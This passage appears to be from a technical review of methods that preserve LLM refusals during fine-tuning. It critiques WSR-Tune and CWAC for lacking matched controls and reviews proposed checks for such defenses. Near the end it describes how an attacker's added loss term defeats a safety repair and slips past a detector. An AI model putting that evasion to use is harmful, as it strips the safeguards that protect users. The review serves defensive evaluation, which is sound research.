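The redundant units are a weak control, and random neurons would have been a stronger one. Li and Kim picked the redundant units because they had the lowest scores for both safety and utility, so removing them was likely to change little.

The utility-critical units are a better comparison, because removing them damaged the model far more but ended fewer refusals. General damage therefore probably doesn't explain the 84% and 93%, provided the scorer doesn't count garbled text as safe. Removing these units raised perplexity on ordinary text from 6.5 to 180 on Llama-2 and from 7.7 to 269 on Llama-3, so much of the output may have been garbled.

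The safety-critical neurons probably matter for refusals in these two models, but removing them can't show whether freezing them protects refusals better than freezing other neurons.

### When freezing 1% works as well as freezing 50%

WSR-Tune starts from the idea that single weights are the wrong place to look for safety, because refusals may depend on combinations of many weights. Kim, Won and colleagues run harmful prompts with refusals through the model and record the inputs to each weight matrix W. If H is the matrix whose columns are these inputs, a singular value decomposition of HHᵀ gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the inputs point along them. With these directions as the columns of U, the matrix in new coordinates is

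W̃ = WU.

Each coefficient in W̃ combines a whole row of the original weights. The method scores the coefficients by the size of their gradients on refusals, freezes the top 10% in each matrix, and trains the rest.

Varying the frozen share on Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a surprising result.

| Coefficients frozen | ASR | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary coordinates | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
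| 5% | 6.4% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 38.4% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 40.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 37.8% |

Freezing 1% of the coefficients lowered the ASR by 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and freezing another 49% lowered it by less than two more. The number of frozen coefficients therefore can't explain the gain. But in ordinary coordinates, the benefit grew with the frozen share. On another safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%.

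Kim, Won and colleagues would say the range is flat because the new coordinates concentrate safety in very few coefficients, so the first 1% already covers most of it. That may be right, but the change of coordinates could also protect refusals without any freezing.

Under plain gradient descent, the rotation couldn't change the trained model. If G is the gradient for W, the gradient for W̃ is GU. A step of −ηGU, converted back to ordinary weights, is −ηGUUᵀ = −ηG, the same step as without the rotation. But the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). AdamW's first step is about equally long in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1). If the coordinates are first rotated so that one axis lines up with the gradient, the step points along (3, 1) in the original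 coordinates, so the same data can produce a different model.

That model could plausibly be safer because AdamW tends to even out step sizes across coordinates, and most of the new coordinates carry little of the input from safety prompts. More of the weight change could then fall in directions that hardly affect the model's responses to those prompts.

Two more arms would separate the explanations, one using the new coordinates with nothing frozen and the other using them with a random 1% frozen. Kim, Won and colleagues report neither. The coordinates would explain the result if the first arm had an ASR near 7%, and the choice of coefficients would explain it if both arms had an ASR near 20%.

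They tried a random change of coordinates on the output side of each matrix, but this isn't a control for location because the input directions still came from safety prompts and the method still froze the highest-scoring coefficients.

One of these output-side tests only reordered the rows of each matrix and flipped some signs. Neither operation changes which coefficients score highest or how AdamW trains them, so the result should have been identical apart from rounding and other chance effects. But the ASR was 8.4% instead of 6.9%, and accuracy was 40.0% instead of 39.0%. Differences of about 1.5 points can evidently arise by chance, even with the same random seed. All the results come from one seed, so there is no better estimate of this variation.

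In the main ablation, Kim, Won and colleagues froze the highest-scoring weights in ordinary coordinates. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this achieved 84% of WSR-Tune's safety gain, with an ASR of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%. The new coordinates lowered the ASR by another 2.3 points in one run, but would have lowered it by only 0.8 if the reordered run had been the main one. WSR-Tune's whole gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 0.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 on Gemma-2-9B. The gain was much larger on Llama-2-13B, where the ASR fell from 10.0% to 1.4%.

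Fine-tuning also did little damage to ordinary refusals. Even without protection, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 0% on plain harmful prompts. The averages in the table come entirely from three kinds of jailbreak. The results tables contain no score for the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much resistance to jailbreaks there was to protect.

The frozen coefficients don't look very specific to safety either. On new prompts, the directions frozen at the 10% setting held 53% of the input energy (the summed squares of the inputs) for safety examples and 36% for math problems. In ordinary coordinates the figures were 32% and 29%, so the new coordinates do separate the two kinds of text better.

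Kim, Won and colleagues also repeated the selection with other data. The ASR was 8.8% when the directions came from one safety dataset and the importance scores from another, and 7.5% when the two datasets were swapped. Using only a tenth of the data for the scores gave 7.0%. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method, but they have two possible explanations. The different datasets may have selected the same coefficients, or the choice of coefficients to freeze may not matter much. Publishing the overlap between the selections would help to distinguish these explanations, and so would the random arm.

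### Testing the parts of a method

Papers on new methods often contain an "ablation study", but the term usually means switching off one part of the method, as it does in CWAC, not removing the located region from the model.

The weight part of Peng and colleagues' method records the inputs to each MLP output matrix while the model refuses harmful prompts. It allows weight changes only in directions where those inputs are close to zero, so the matrix's output on those prompts barely changes. The activation part uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues pick 100 features linked to refusals and penalize changes in them on harmful prompts during training.

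They tested each part alone. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three tasks.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight part only | Activation part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

These averages follow from the three task scores. The paper gives an average of 17.8% for the weight part on Llama-2-7B, which doesn't match its task scores and makes the benefit of combining the parts look larger than it was. On Mistral, the weight part alone was safer than the full method, but its task accuracy was four points lower.

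The study shows that both parts contribute to the gain, with most of it coming from the weight part. It doesn't test whether the safety behavior is located in the chosen directions and features. Because the weight part also discards some of every update, a fair control would project the update onto equally many random directions and scale the result to the same size. For the activation part, the control would penalize changes in 100 random features on the same harmful prompts. This would test whether the gain comes simply from exposing the model to harmful prompts at every step.

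Some of the unprotected runs also look poorly tuned. On a set of medical questions, Mistral's accuracy was 64.5% without protection and 90.7% with CWAC, while unsafe answers fell from 60.7% to 15.4%. A restriction on training doesn't normally raise accuracy by 26 points. The unprotected run more likely went badly, perhaps because the learning rate was too high, in which case a lower rate might also have reduced unsafe answers.

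### How many gains survived a matched control

Of the nine methods, three have a gain that someone compared with another region, another direction or an equally small weight change.

AsFT's gain held up in its own paper's comparison with a different direction, so it has passed the test of direction but not yet the test of size. The evidence for Safe LoRA is mixed. A similar projection did better than norm-matched shrinkage in one retest, but another projection did worse than random directions in a second. SPPFT's gain did not hold up in the retest on harmful data.

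Three methods are known to have been tested. One passed, one passed in part and one failed. Only the first comparison came from the paper that proposed the method. The WSR-Tune and CWAC papers report no such control. The papers on the remaining four methods may contain controls that this count misses, so three is a minimum.

WSR-Tune and CWAC may well protect refusals better than ordinary fine-tuning does, but they lack evidence that the located region is the reason.

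### Five checks, and whether they suit accidental harm

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defense based on a located region. The defense should hold against an attacker who knows about it, and it should give the defender some sign when it has failed. Researchers should also report the range of doses over which it works, score it on harmless prompts and compare it with a matched control. Many protections are meant only for customers whose data contain a few harmful examples by mistake, so they may not need to pass all five.

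An informed attacker is the least fair test of such a method. One repair removes the two largest directions of an update. Lee and colleagues beat it by adding a term to the training loss that spreads the update evenly over all 16 available directions, and the model still refused nothing after the repair. No customer would add that term by accident, but a company that sells fine-tuning to the public can't assume that all its customers are honest. A method that fails this test should therefore at least come with a clear statement of who it is for.

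Testing for accidental harm calls for a milder version of the same check, in which the tester varies the settings that honest customers vary. These changes can weaken a protection even when nobody is trying to evade it. When the adapter was extended from the attention matrices to all seven matrices in each layer, the same repair restored only 74% of the original refusals, down from 99%.

Reporting results for a range of harmful-data amounts is fair to every method, and it matters most for methods meant to guard against accidents. On Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the located layers preserved safety with five and ten harmful examples but had failed by 25. In the mixed datasets that Lee and colleagues used, 5% meant only five harmful examples, but in a dataset of 10,000 it would mean 500. Whether freezing would still work there depends on whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the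 data matters more, so a useful report would vary both.

Testing with harmless prompts is also fair and easy to run. For honest customers, the check should also include the task they are paying for. AsFT's low accuracy on school math would be a serious problem for a customer even if the model never refused a harmless question.

The matched control is fair whenever a paper claims that location matters. If a developer claims only that the model stays safe, a method that fails this check may still be useful, but the failure suggests that something simpler would work. The control also has to be run on the kind of fine-tuning the method is meant for, which means ordinary fine-tunes if the method is meant for accidents. Lee and colleagues illustrate the check with harmful fine-tunes designed to evade repair, where norm-matched shrinkage did as well as projection. Both restored refusals to 92–98%,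 about the original model's rate, so neither could have done visibly better. In the ordinary fine-tunes, where there was room for a difference, projection did better.

Detecting when a repair has failed is useful but not essential. Lee and colleagues built a detector that measures how evenly an update spreads over its directions, and set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes. It caught only three of the 14 failed repairs, and all three came from the attack that spreads the update. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes. A provider dealing with accidents can more easily run a few hundred harmful prompts through the finished model and count the refusals. That check can miss a hidden backdoor, but an honest customer is unlikely to have planted one.
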